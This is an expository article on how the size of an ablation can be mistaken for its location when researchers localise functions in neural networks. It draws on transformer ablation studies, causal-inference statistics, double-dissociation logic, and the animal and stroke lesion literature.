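# Confounds from lesion extent in ablation studies of neural network components

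## What an ablation shows, and how its extent can be mistaken for its location

In an ablation, a researcher disables part of a trained neural network and observes what the network then fails to do. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer a brain region's function from the deficits that follow damage to it, and many papers on networks keep the word "lesion". Researchers usually compare ablations. If disabling one part hurts grammar more than disabling another, they conclude that the first part has more to do with grammar. That inference fails if the ablations also differed in size, because the larger one may have hurt grammar simply by doing more damage overall. The extent of the lesion is then a confound, a variable that changes along with the one under study and could produce the same result. Brain researchers have argued about this confound since Karl Lashley, who held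 that the amount of cortex a rat lost mattered more to its maze learning than the location.

### From a deficit to a function

Most of the evidence on language models comes from transformers, the kind of network that nearly all of them use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds the result of a computation back in. A layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that run in parallel, and its weights are in four matrices. The query and key matrices together determine which tokens a head draws on, the value matrix determines what information the head takes from them, and the output matrix writes that information back to the residual stream. The feed-forward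 half works on each token separately. Its gate and up matrices expand the vector into a wider one, and its down matrix shrinks the result and writes it back. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesioned these seven matrices one at a time in five small language models. A component, meaning the part that a researcher ablates, can also be a single unit, one head, a whole layer or a direction in the space of activations.

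The effect of an ablation is a difference between two runs. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M),

where M is the model, A the component and P a measure of performance, in their case the average error on a task. Disabling A is less simple than the notation suggests, since the next computation needs some value in its place. Zero ablation puts in zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average value over a set of inputs, and resample ablation puts in the value it had on another, randomly drawn input.

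All three erase whatever the component had computed about the current input, but they do very different amounts of harm. Li and Janson searched for the constant that harms predictions least and tested it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences where the model must work out who received something. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as zeros and 33.0% as much as the mean. They attribute the excess to "spoofing", in which the replacement value disrupts later computation by carrying false information about the input or clashing with what other parts have computed. A large share of a measured deficit can therefore come from the replacement value rather than from removing the component's contribution.

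Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation studies inherited a rule from lesion studies. If damage to a region produces a behavioural deficit, researchers assume that the region was involved in producing the behaviour. They add that ablation can show that a model uses something, but not how. Saying that a region was "involved" is also a weak claim. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that single units often help represent several concepts at once, so disabling one disturbs activity well beyond any single function.

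Researchers usually want to make a stronger claim, a localisation claim, that a function depends on one component more than on others. Such a claim requires a comparison between components, and the extent of the ablations can confound that comparison. Millière and Buckner recall that early connectionist researchers disabled units at random and found that performance fell gradually as the damage mounted. If damage lowers performance wherever it occurs, a component that receives a larger ablation will look more important for almost any task tested.

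### Three senses of extent

"Extent" can mean three different quantities. The first is the amount removed, which is the number or fraction of weights, units or heads that the researcher disables. It can be counted without running the network. Roll and colleagues control it through severity, the expected fraction of a chosen matrix's weights that they set to zero.

Internal disturbance is how much an ablation changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. One can measure it by running the intact and ablated networks on the same text and taking the length of the difference between their residual-stream vectors.

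Output damage is the change in the network's overall output. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and a standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(w) is the probability that the intact model gives to token w, and Q(w) the probability that the ablated model gives to it, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / Q(w) ),

with the sum running over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the intact model gives two candidate tokens 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives them 0.5 each, it comes to 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It measures departure from the intact model and not error as such, so an ablation that happened to correct a mistake would also raise it. Many studies report accuracy instead, or perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability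 to the words that actually come next.

These quantities can differ widely. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a single weight in Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion of them. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, roughly what guessing would give. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, but zeroing the two down-matrix weights of largest magnitude in Llama 3.2 1B left perplexity at 11.96. Each ablation removed a tiny fraction of the network. However, the destructive weights were found by looking for spikes in activation and the harmless ones by ranking magnitude, so Llama may have critical weights that the ranking missed.

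The size of the output damage also depends on how it is measured. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights multiplied perplexity by more than four thousand but lowered ARC-Easy accuracy only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A researcher who matched ablations on one measure would not have matched them on the other.

Large removals can have very little effect. Researchers who prune networks to reduce the computing resources they need often remove the entire attention half or feed-forward half of a layer. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites results in which removing eight attention halves lowered Mistral's average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight feed-forward halves lowered it to 0.534. The same two removals lowered a LLaMA model's average accuracy from 0.682 to 0.681 and 0.619, respectively.

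The ranking of the two halves in these figures depends on the task. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports the same kind of removal in E5-Mistral, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. Removing 16 attention halves brought retrieval scores close to zero on several datasets, while removing feed-forward halves did less harm. Removing 16 feed-forward halves also hurt less than removing eight whole layers, although it took out more parameters.

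### Why extent and location go together

The extent of an ablation tends to vary with its location, most obviously because components differ in size. This can bias a localisation claim, whereas random variation in extent across components would only add noise.

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models that Roll and colleagues lesioned, makes a convenient example. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, gives a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide and a feed-forward width of 8,192. It also gives 32 query heads but only eight key-value heads, each 64 numbers wide, because several query heads share one set of keys and values. The key matrix therefore turns 2,048 numbers into 8 × 64 = 512. A copy of Meta's own parameter file, also on Hugging Face, agrees on the width, the head counts and the 16 layers. The matrices in one layer then have these sizes:

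| Matrix | Shape | Weights | Expected number zeroed at severity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, output (each) | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 1,048,576 |
| Key, value (each) | 2,048 × 512 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 |
| Gate, up, down (each) | 2,048 × 8,192 (down: 8,192 × 2,048) | 16,777,216 | 4,194,304 |

At any given severity, a lesion removes 16 times as many weights from the gate matrix as from the key matrix. The lowest nonzero severity Roll and colleagues used was 0.25, which zeroes four times as many gate weights as the entire key matrix contains. Matching the size of the key matrix would require a gate severity of 1/16, or 0.0625. Their design therefore has no pair of lesions that remove equal numbers of weights from these two matrices.

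It is not obvious whether a fair comparison should match severity or the number of weights ablated. Equal severity affects the same share of each matrix but very different numbers of weights, while ablating equal numbers would destroy the key matrix and leave the gate matrix almost whole. The imbalance also varies between models. By the table's totals, the feed-forward half of a Llama 3.2 1B layer has 4.8 times as many weights as the attention half (50.3 million against 10.5 million). In the models that *GatePrune* (2025) examines, the ratio is two to one.

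Layers of unequal size cause the same problem in image networks. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed fixed proportions of the filters in each convolutional layer of VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, and noted that the same proportion could mean different numbers of filters in different layers. Increasing the proportion from 10% to 25% made the loss much worse in some layers but barely changed it in layer 40, so the effect of additional damage depended on its location.

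Ablations can also be unbalanced because researchers often rank parts by some score and disable the highest-ranked ones, which may be unevenly spread over the network. When Subramanian and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude across all layers and all seven kinds of matrix, 80% of the top 10 and 52% of the top 100 were in down matrices. Ablating those 100 weights to find which matrix type matters most would mean comparing 52 weights in one type with 48 spread over the other six.

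*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that the layers a pruning method removes can also depend on the calibration set-up, meaning the conditions under which the method scores the layers. It concludes that redundancy is not a fixed property of a layer. This complicates localisation, because different layers of the same network can appear unimportant when the scoring changes.

Activations also differ in scale across the network. Earlier work reviewed by Subramanian and colleagues found that a few dimensions of the hidden state have values far larger than the rest, and that some of these outliers stay the same whatever the input. Zeroing one of these constant outliers changes the hidden state greatly, while replacing it with its mean hardly changes the state, because the value was already nearly constant. Two researchers who ablate the same dimension by these different methods could therefore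 agree on how much they removed but report very different deficits.

Depth also matters, because damage in an early layer alters the residual stream that every later layer reads. The error may grow as it passes through those layers, or they may correct it. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes removing one layer at a time from deep language models. Removing one of the first few layers pushed perplexity above 10,000, which fits the idea that early damage spreads. Beyond the first layer, though, the harm grew with depth. Other pruning studies, surveyed in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), have repeatedly found the higher layers easier to remove. These findings conflict on the later layers, but the models and removal methods differ enough that neither finding refutes the other. In both, the damage to the output depends on which layer is removed, so matching ablations on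 the number of layers does not match them on damage.

### Two readings of a larger deficit

Meyes and colleagues also trained a very small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, and removed those units one at a time. Each removal took out the same amount, one unit with its 784 incoming weights, but the drop in overall accuracy ranged from 1.4 percentage points for unit 6 to 44.5 for unit 12. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and affected the digit 1 much more than any other. Removing unit 12, by contrast, lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9.

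A researcher who tested only the digit 1 would see a very large deficit after removing unit 12, and could explain it in two ways. Recognising 1s might depend especially on unit 12, or removing the unit might have done extensive damage that impaired recognition of many digits, including 1s. The score on the 1s and the number of units removed are equally consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing between them requires testing the other digits, and in this network those results support the second explanation for unit 12 and the first for unit 19.

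## When stratifying by extent isolates a component's effect

The ablations of units 12 and 19 at least removed the same amount. More often, the ablations in a study also differ in extent. A researcher can then stratify by extent, comparing components only within groups of ablations of the same or nearly the same extent (strata) and averaging the differences across the groups.

### A worked example

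Suppose a researcher ablates a network 100 times in region A and 100 times in region B, and records how many points each ablation takes off a grammar test. Small ablations cost 5 points and large ones cost 25, wherever they fall. In region A, 80 of the ablations are large and 20 are small. In region B, 20 are large and 80 are small. The average losses are

A: 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21 points,

B: 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 points.

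Location has no effect in this network, but pooling the ablations makes grammar seem to depend more on A, by 12 points. The difference is zero among large ablations and among small ones.

Now let A matter, so that any ablation there costs 4 points more than the same ablation in B:

| | Small ablations | Large ablations | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 9 | 29 | 25 |
| Region B | 5 | 25 | 9 |
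| A minus B | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The pooled gap is 16 points, of which 12 still come from the unequal mix of sizes. The stratified gap is 4, the true effect. As a formula, the stratified estimate is

D = Σₑ wₑ · [ mean loss(A, e) − mean loss(B, e) ],

where e runs over the extent groups and the weights wₑ add up to one. Both regions get the same weights. Pooling goes wrong because it weights A's losses by A's mix of sizes and B's losses by B's mix.

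Medical statisticians use the same estimate when doctors have given a treatment mostly to sicker patients. *Evaluating treatment effectiveness under model misspecification* defines it as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients with the same background characteristics, averaged over those characteristics. The result can be read as a causal effect only if researchers have measured every characteristic that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Extent is rarely the only such characteristic in an ablation study. Depth, the choice of model and the replacement value can all vary with the component, so Roll and colleagues compare components only at the same layer of the same model and at the same severity.

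Matching on many variables at once leaves few ablations in each group. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that cases can instead be matched on one suitable summary of those variables, such as the probability that a case with those values receives the treatment. For ablations, this would be the probability that an ablation with a given size, depth and so on falls in A rather than B. The proof requires that the variables include everything relevant, so this method does not correct for a relevant variable that a study left out.

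The weights matter when the effect of location changes with size. If ablating A did 2 points more damage than ablating B for small ablations and 6 points more for large ones, equal weights would give an average difference of 4, the mix of sizes in A would give 5.2, and the mix in B would give 2.8. Each average is correct for a different collection of ablations, but reporting only one hides how the effect changes with size. Such a change is a real possibility, because the effect of heavier damage varied from layer to layer in the image network described earlier.

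Stratifying also reduces precision, because the comparison within each size relies on a group of only 20 ablations, the small ones in A or the large ones in B. If losses within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference within each size has a standard error of 10 · √(1/80 + 1/20) = 2.5, and the equally weighted average of the two differences has a standard error of about 1.8. An effect of 4 points is then only a little more than twice its standard error. With 50 ablations of each size in each region, the standard error would be 1.4. Researchers ablating a network can choose this balanced design, unlike those studying stroke patients, who cannot choose the lesions.

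### Missing overlap

Suppose instead that every ablation in A is large and every ablation in B is small, so no size group contains both regions. Including the true effect of location, ablations in A cause an average of 29 points of harm and those in B cause 5. The 24-point gap could come from 20 points due to size and 4 due to location, from location alone, or from 30 points due to size with A's location reducing the harm by 6. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and repeating the same ablations thousands of times would not help to choose between them.

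The missing condition is overlap, which statisticians also call positivity. For every extent group e in the comparison, it requires

0 < P(A | e) < 1,

where P(A | e) is the share of the ablations in that group that fall in A. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) distinguishes combinations that are impossible from combinations that are possible but happen to be absent from the data. The Llama matrices described earlier show a version of both. No key lesion can equal a gate lesion that zeroes more weights than the whole key matrix contains. Smaller gate lesions would have equals, and they are absent only because the experiment used no severities that low. Adding them would allow a comparison for very light damage to the gate matrix, but it would leave open what happens when half of that matrix is gone. As the same paper points out, restricting an analysis to the region of overlap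 changes the quantity it estimates.

Some statistical methods return an estimate even when groups are empty. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality* (2022), a study of kidney patients, explains that its method fills the empty groups by extrapolation, assuming that the treatment effect does not vary with the confounders. For ablations, this would mean assuming that the A-minus-B difference is the same at every extent. If A had medium and large ablations and B had small and medium ones, the researcher would measure the difference among the medium ablations and apply it to the small and large ones. This may be reasonable between neighbouring extents, but it is much harder to defend between a nearly intact matrix and one that has been completely removed.

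### Strata that are too wide, and curves of the wrong shape

If the groups are wide, size can still confound the comparison even when the ablations of components A and B overlap in extent. Suppose the loss is 50 points times the fraction of a component removed, location has no effect, and all ablations above one half go into a single "large" group. If the ablations in that group remove an average of 0.9 of A and 0.6 of B, the average losses are 45 and 30 points. The stratified comparison then shows a 15-point difference due entirely to size.

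This is residual confounding, which is confounding that remains within strata. If the relation is a straight line, it equals the slope times the difference in average extent, so the width of the stratum limits it. In this example, it can reach 25 points in a stratum that spans half the range, 5 in one that spans a tenth, and 1 in one that spans a fiftieth. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) lists as a common misperception the belief that a continuous variable is still well controlled after researchers have cut it into categories.

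Wide groups can also produce a false pattern across sizes. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* (2019) treats categorising as an extreme form of measurement error and explains how it can make one variable's effect appear to depend on another. If the small ablations above removed 0.2 on average in both regions, the comparison would show no difference between regions for small ablations and a 15-point difference for large ones. A researcher might well infer that A matters only when the ablation is large.

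Fixed severities avoid this almost completely for the fraction of weights removed. Roll and colleagues choose at random which weights to zero, so the actual fraction varies around the intended one, but in a matrix of a million weights at severity 0.25 its standard deviation is only about 0.0004. The number of weights removed, however, still varies widely within each stratum, because the matrices differ so much in size.

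Regression replaces the groups with a curve that relates the loss to extent. The researcher adds a term for location to the model and uses it to estimate the location effect. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* (2022) compares the options for a continuous variable. Categories force the relation into steps, entering the variable as measured generally assumes a straight line, and transformations such as fractional polynomials allow a curve.

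Adjusting for extent with a straight line can be badly misleading when performance has a floor. Suppose removing each tenth of a component lowers performance by 10 points until the network has lost 40 points and is performing at chance. Location again has no effect. Half of the ablations in B remove 0.2 of the component and half remove 0.4, which lowers performance by 20 and 40 points. In A, half remove 0.6 and half remove 0.8, and all of them lower it by 40. The slope is 100 points per unit inside B and zero inside A, so a regression with one common slope estimates it as 50. A's ablations remove 0.4 more on average, so the regression predicts an average loss 20 points larger than B's. The actual loss is only 10 points larger, and the regression attributes the 10-point shortfall to location, as if damage to A were less harmful than damage to B. Plotting the losses against extent would make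 the problem obvious.

### What to hold equal

In these examples, extent means the amount removed. One could do the same arithmetic with internal disturbance or output damage, but the question would change because the ablation itself causes both.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network as a set of variables, each computed from others. One variable depends on another if changing the other can change it while the rest stay fixed. Setting an activation to zero is, in their terms, a hard intervention, which replaces a variable's computation with a constant. Zeroing some of the weights in a matrix is better described as a soft intervention, which replaces the computation with a different one. In both cases the effects run one way, from the component and the amount of it the researcher chose to ablate, through the activations, to the output probabilities and the task score.

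The amount removed is set before the ablation has any downstream effects. Comparing ablations of equal size shows which component's loss harms the task more, through both direct and indirect effects.

Holding internal disturbance equal tests whether an activation shift of a given length does more harm when it comes from ablating A than from ablating B. Only the direction of the shift can make a difference, so the comparison leaves out the effect of vector size, even for a component that matters because it normally writes very large vectors. The comparison is therefore much better suited to claims about what a direction in activation space represents than to claims about how heavily the intact network relies on a component.

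Matching on output damage removes still more of the difference between components. Suppose that ablating a tenth of A produces a KL divergence of 2, and ablating a tenth of B produces a divergence of 1. If grammar scores fall by 10 points per unit of divergence, plus 3 points when the damage is in A, the losses are 23 and 10 points, a difference of 13. Among ablations with equal divergence, the difference is 3 points, because matching removes the 10 points caused by A's greater overall damage. The full 13 points measure how much more grammar suffers from the loss of A, while the remaining 3 reflect only the kind of deficit, that is, whether damage to A harms grammar more than equally large damage to B.

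Even the narrower answer can be wrong, because ablations in two regions may produce the same output damage in different ways, and the difference may affect grammar. Suppose that ablating A rather than B adds one unit of output damage and lowers the grammar score by 4 points, and that hitting one of the rare critical weights described earlier adds one unit and lowers the score by 10 points. Among ablations with exactly one unit of damage, those in A missed the critical weights and lowered the score by 4 points, while those in B hit one and lowered it by 10. A therefore appears 6 points less harmful than B at equal damage, although ablating A lowers the score by 4 points more than ablating B, whether or not the ablation hits a critical weight.

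Statisticians call a variable with two causes of this sort a collider, and a variable that carries part of an effect, like the divergence in the previous example, a mediator. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026), in *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, warn that adjusting for such variables can hide real associations or create false ones. They study stroke, where researchers disagree about whether to control for lesion volume. In one of their simulations, location alone caused the deficit, yet controlling for volume cut the median number of significant voxels (small cubes of the brain image) from 584 to 11.

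Roll and colleagues match attention and feed-forward lesions on model, layer and severity, which they set in advance, and also on output length or number of symptoms, which are consequences of the lesion. They match on these consequences to check that feed-forward lesions do not simply produce more symptoms of the same kind. This is appropriate because the question is about the kind of symptoms, not their number. However, the result cannot show which lesion does more harm, and the collider problem applies to it.

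### Fragile tasks and single dissociations

Many researchers guard against general damage by reporting selectivity, an ablation's effect on the target task beyond its effect on other tasks. Selectivity can itself grow with lesion extent, so it needs to be compared at equal extent, as raw losses do. Suppose each unit of overall damage lowers a grammar score by 3 points and an arithmetic score by 1 point. An ablation that does 10 units of damage lowers the scores by 30 and 10 points, so its selectivity for grammar is 20. One that does 2 units lowers them by 6 and 2 points, so its selectivity is 4. The larger ablation looks five times as specific to grammar only because it does more damage. Dividing the losses instead of subtracting them gives a ratio of 3 both times, but only because both losses in this example are proportional to overall damage.

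Neuropsychologists faced the same problem in animals and patients. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes Lashley's finding that damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex, wherever it occurred, disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. A 30% lesion anywhere in the cortex would therefore disturb the first habit and spare the second. This is a single dissociation, in which an ablation harms only one of two tasks, but here it reveals nothing about location.

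Hans-Lukas Teuber, quoted by Davies, suggested in 1955 that a large enough lesion might have both a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that perhaps depends on its size. A lesion that impairs vision but spares touch might then show only that vision is more vulnerable. In 1988 Tim Shallice gave this problem its usual name, the resource artefact. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer separate systems for the two, since rare words are harder to read. Shallice's *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (1991) again lists differences in the resources that tasks need among the artefacts that can mislead studies of single patients.

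### Why a crossed double dissociation is different

The standard remedy is a double dissociation, in which one ablation harms task X more and another harms task Y more. Davies, following Shallice, shows that this description covers two patterns, and that overall damage can produce one of them.

Suppose task Y loses 50 points times the damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Task X is robust at first and loses nothing until the damage reaches 0.5, after which it loses 2 points for every further hundredth. A mild and a severe ablation then give these losses:

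| | Loss on X | Loss on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mild ablation (damage 0.4) | 0 | 20 |
| Severe ablation (damage 0.9) | 80 | 45 |

The severe ablation harms both tasks more than the mild one does, as one would expect if it were simply larger. But the mild ablation harms Y more than X, and the severe one does the reverse. If the two ablations were in different components, one could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that the components serve different tasks.

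A crossed double dissociation compares two ablations on each task. Ablation A harms task X more than ablation B does, and B harms task Y more than A does. Differences in overall damage cannot produce this pattern if performance on both tasks worsens as a single damage quantity increases.

Let a and b be the damage that the two ablations do. Let the loss on X be g(damage) and the loss on Y be h(damage), where g and h never decrease as damage grows. Both functions may curve, have thresholds or level off, and they may differ in any way.

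1. A harms X more than B does, so g(a) > g(b). If a were no greater than b, then g(a) could not exceed g(b). Hence a > b.
2. B harms Y more than A does, so h(b) > h(a). By the same reasoning, b > a.
3. Both cannot be true, so no single damage quantity can have produced the two results.

This argument doesn't require the researcher to measure the damage, know the shape of the curves or match the ablations for size. It works even when one component has received only large ablations and the other only small ones, where stratifying fails. But it assumes that both losses rise with the same quantity, which can be false. For instance, if damage made a model's answers shorter, a score that rewards brevity could improve while accuracy fell. A larger ablation would then do better than a smaller one on the brevity score and worse on accuracy.

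In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and that researchers should look for a reversed association, which is any non-monotonic relation between two tasks. Suppose three ablations lower scores on task X by 10, 20 and 30 points, and on task Y by 10, 20 and 15 points. Both losses rise from the first ablation to the second, but from the second to the third the loss on X rises while the loss on Y falls. If each loss only rose or only fell as the damage grew, the two would always change in the same direction or always in opposite directions.

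Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, worked out which assumptions each test needs. If performance on both tasks is assumed to change monotonically with the underlying process, in either direction, a reversed association rules out a single process. If both are also assumed to change in the same direction, the crossed pattern is enough, as proved above. They also corrected a claim by Dunn and Kirsner that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently. In their counterexample, performance is the sum of two processes, p₁ and p₂, and p₂ always equals −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards. An ablation could behave like this if it removed something useful and something harmful at different rates. The loss would then not rise steadily with the amount removed.

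The crossing has to involve two tasks. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that a cross-over between two experimental factors on a single measure is compatible with one module. For example, suppose ablating A hurts grammar more than ablating B when the ablations are small, but less when they are large. Overall damage alone accounts for this crossing if small ablations of A and B cause 3 and 2 units of damage, and large ones cause 4 and 6.

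Henson adds that noise makes the refutation a matter of evidence rather than logic, and researchers have accepted weak evidence too readily. They used to classify a patient as impaired on one task and normal on the other even if the two scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) found that patients with equal deficits on the two tasks very often met the conventional criteria for a dissociation. A crossed double dissociation requires a reliable difference between the ablations on X and a reliable difference in the opposite direction on Y. This is fairly easy to meet in networks, since one can repeat an ablation with new random masks and new test items until the noise is small.

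### Reading the pattern

The location of an ablation can matter even when one of two ablations does more harm on every task, but size alone could also produce that pattern. Suppose ablating A lowers grammar scores by 30 points and arithmetic scores by 20, while ablating B lowers them by 5 and 10. Ablating A does more harm on both tasks, so a difference in ablation size would be enough to explain the results.

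Repeating the ablations at several severities gives a stronger test. If one damage quantity determined both losses, and both rose strictly with it, ablations at any location would lie on the same rising curve of grammar loss against arithmetic loss. A lighter ablation of A that lowers the arithmetic score by 10 points should then lower the grammar score by 5, as B's did. If it reliably lowers the grammar score by 14, one damage quantity cannot explain the results. Arithmetic loss is a consequence of the ablation, but matching on it is legitimate here because the hypothesis predicts the same curve whatever caused the damage. The test is unreliable where the arithmetic score has not begun to fall or has already reached its floor, because ablations that do very different amounts of damage then have the same arithmetic loss.

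Ruling out a single quantity of damage as the explanation does not show what either component does. If a researcher ablated A with zeros and B with averages, the replacement values could disturb later computation in different ways and so affect different tasks. The same could happen if A were in an early layer and B in a late one. The researcher also has to match the type of replacement value and the layer depth before a crossed pattern counts as evidence about the components.

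Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, argues that even a perfect double dissociation does not establish separate systems. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet both foods pass through the same digestive system, with perhaps a small chemical difference at a late stage. Roll and colleagues note that Plaut and Shallice had already produced crossed deficits in 1993 by damaging a network without separate modules. This objection is much more serious for claims about modules than for localisation claims, which are only comparative. A tiny part that one task needs and the other does not is enough to satisfy a localisation claim.

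Chater's case of back-up routes is more troublesome. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand cannot write but can pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. The injuries produce a full double dissociation, although both tasks ordinarily use both parts, because each task has a substitute for a different part. An ablated network may likewise have another way to do one task but not the other. The double dissociation then correctly shows which task fails without which component, but it can mislead researchers about how much each task uses that component in the intact network.

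## Evidence from brain lesions: correcting for lesion volume

Neuroscientists faced the problem of lesion extent long before anyone ablated a neural network, and they still disagree about how to correct for it. Unlike researchers who operate on animals, those who study stroke patients can't choose where the lesions are, and strokes that reach certain parts of the brain tend to be large.

### Lashley's rats

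Karl Lashley trained rats in mazes before or after destroying part of their cortex, and counted their errors. He drew two principles from the results in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). Mass action is the principle that performance falls in proportion to the amount of cortex lost. In the wording quoted in *The Influence of “Background Theories”* (Liggieri, 2026), the rate at which an animal forms some habits depends on the extent of the injury and is "independent of the position within any part of the cortex". Equipotentiality is the principle that one intact part of the cortex can take over what another part did.

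The evidence that lesion extent affected learning was strong. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley trained 127 rats with cortical lesions on mazes with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys. The correlation between the percentage of cortex destroyed and the number of errors averaged 0.72. Even rats that had lost less than 10% of the cortex made about 50% more errors than intact rats. But the correlation depended on the task. In earlier experiments it was 0.86 for learning a maze with eight blind alleys and 0.30 for a maze with one, and none was found for pattern vision after lesions in the visual cortex. Lashley and Wiley accepted that some abilities depend on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way.

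Some of Lashley's successors objected that mass action in mazes is compatible with highly specialised areas. *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a textbook account from W. W. Norton, explains that a rat learning a maze can use touch, smell, hearing and sight. It may store the associations for each in a different place, in which case a larger lesion removes more of them. Suppose a cortex has ten areas of equal size, each storing one kind of cue, and losing any one kind adds 10 errors. A lesion that removes 30% of the cortex by destroying three areas would add 30 errors. Errors would rise with the size of the lesion regardless of its location, even though each area stored a different kind of cue. A test that required only one kind of cue would reveal the specialisation.

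Factors other than lesion extent may also have affected the rats' individual scores. In the smallest maze, a rat that had lost 24.6% of its cortex made 396 errors, and one that had lost 25.2% made 41. The 15 intact rats in that maze made between 4 and 55. One pair of rats is not enough to tell whether lesion location explains the difference. However, Lashley and Wiley conceded that Lashley's 1929 comparison of cortical areas had been weak. It used few animals, and the groups he compared had overlapping lesions, which could have made their average scores more similar.

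Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, stratified some of Lashley's 1929 data by lesion extent. Lashley had trained rats on a maze before surgery and tested their memory of it afterwards. Thirteen rats had lesions covering 11.6% to 14.9% of the cortex. Five with damage in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after surgery than before, as did four with parietal damage that extended into frontal or temporal cortex. The remaining four, whose lesions largely missed the parieto-occipital region, did not make significantly more errors.

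Lesion extent still mattered, because five rats with lesions of under 5% in the same region kept the habit. Thomas also compared each group with its own earlier scores and did not test the groups against each other. The groups were so small that, with four rats, only a very large rise in errors could have reached significance. His reanalysis is better evidence that Lashley's data could not support equipotentiality than that the parieto-occipital region has a special role.

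### Mapping a deficit voxel by voxel

Researchers who study people combine the lesions of many patients. The standard method, voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, works as follows:

1. Researchers scan each patient's brain, outline the damaged tissue and give the patient a behavioural test.
2. Software reshapes every scan to fit one standard brain, so that a given voxel marks the same place in everyone.
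3. At each voxel, a statistical test compares the scores of patients who have damage there with the scores of patients who do not.
4. Because there are tens of thousands of tests, some would look significant by chance. Researchers therefore shuffle the scores among the patients thousands of times, note the largest result from each shuffle, and keep only the voxels whose real result exceeds nearly all of these.

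Lesion-symptom mapping studies usually leave out voxels that very few patients have damaged. The resulting map shows where damage is associated with a worse score.

To correct for volume, researchers most often add it to the test at each voxel as a covariate. Rajashekar, Wilms and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Covariates in Voxel-Wise Lesion-Symptom Mapping*, fitted this regression separately at every voxel i:

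score = β₁ · Lᵢ + β₂ · age + β₃ · volume + β₄ · scan time + error,

where Lᵢ is 1 if the lesion covers the voxel and 0 if it does not. The voxel's own effect is β₁. In their 222 stroke patients, the importance of volume differed from region to region. It was highest in parts of the inferior frontal gyrus, the insula and the caudate, a structure deep in the brain.

Lesion volume and location are correlated in stroke because the same event determines both. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery and the tissue beyond the blockage dies. A blockage in a main artery destroys a large territory, while one in a small branch destroys only a small part of that territory. Lesions that reach the cortex are therefore larger, on average, than lesions confined to the tissue beneath it. In Sperber and colleagues' study of 183 patients, damage at almost every voxel correlated with total lesion volume,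 with a maximum correlation of 0.52.

### Errors that follow the arteries

Strokes follow blood vessels, so they tend to damage certain areas together, which can distort a lesion map even when volume has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a function fails whenever a stroke destroys either half of area A. Of 100 patients, 20 have strokes that cover the first half of A and a neighbouring area B, 20 have strokes that cover the second half of A and B, and 60 have strokes elsewhere. All 40 patients with damage to B have the deficit and nobody else does, so damage to B predicts it perfectly. Damage to either half of A predicts it less well, because 20 of the 80 patients in whom that half is intact also have the deficit. The map will point to B, which has nothing to do with the function. If all the strokes are the same size, correcting for volume will not change this.

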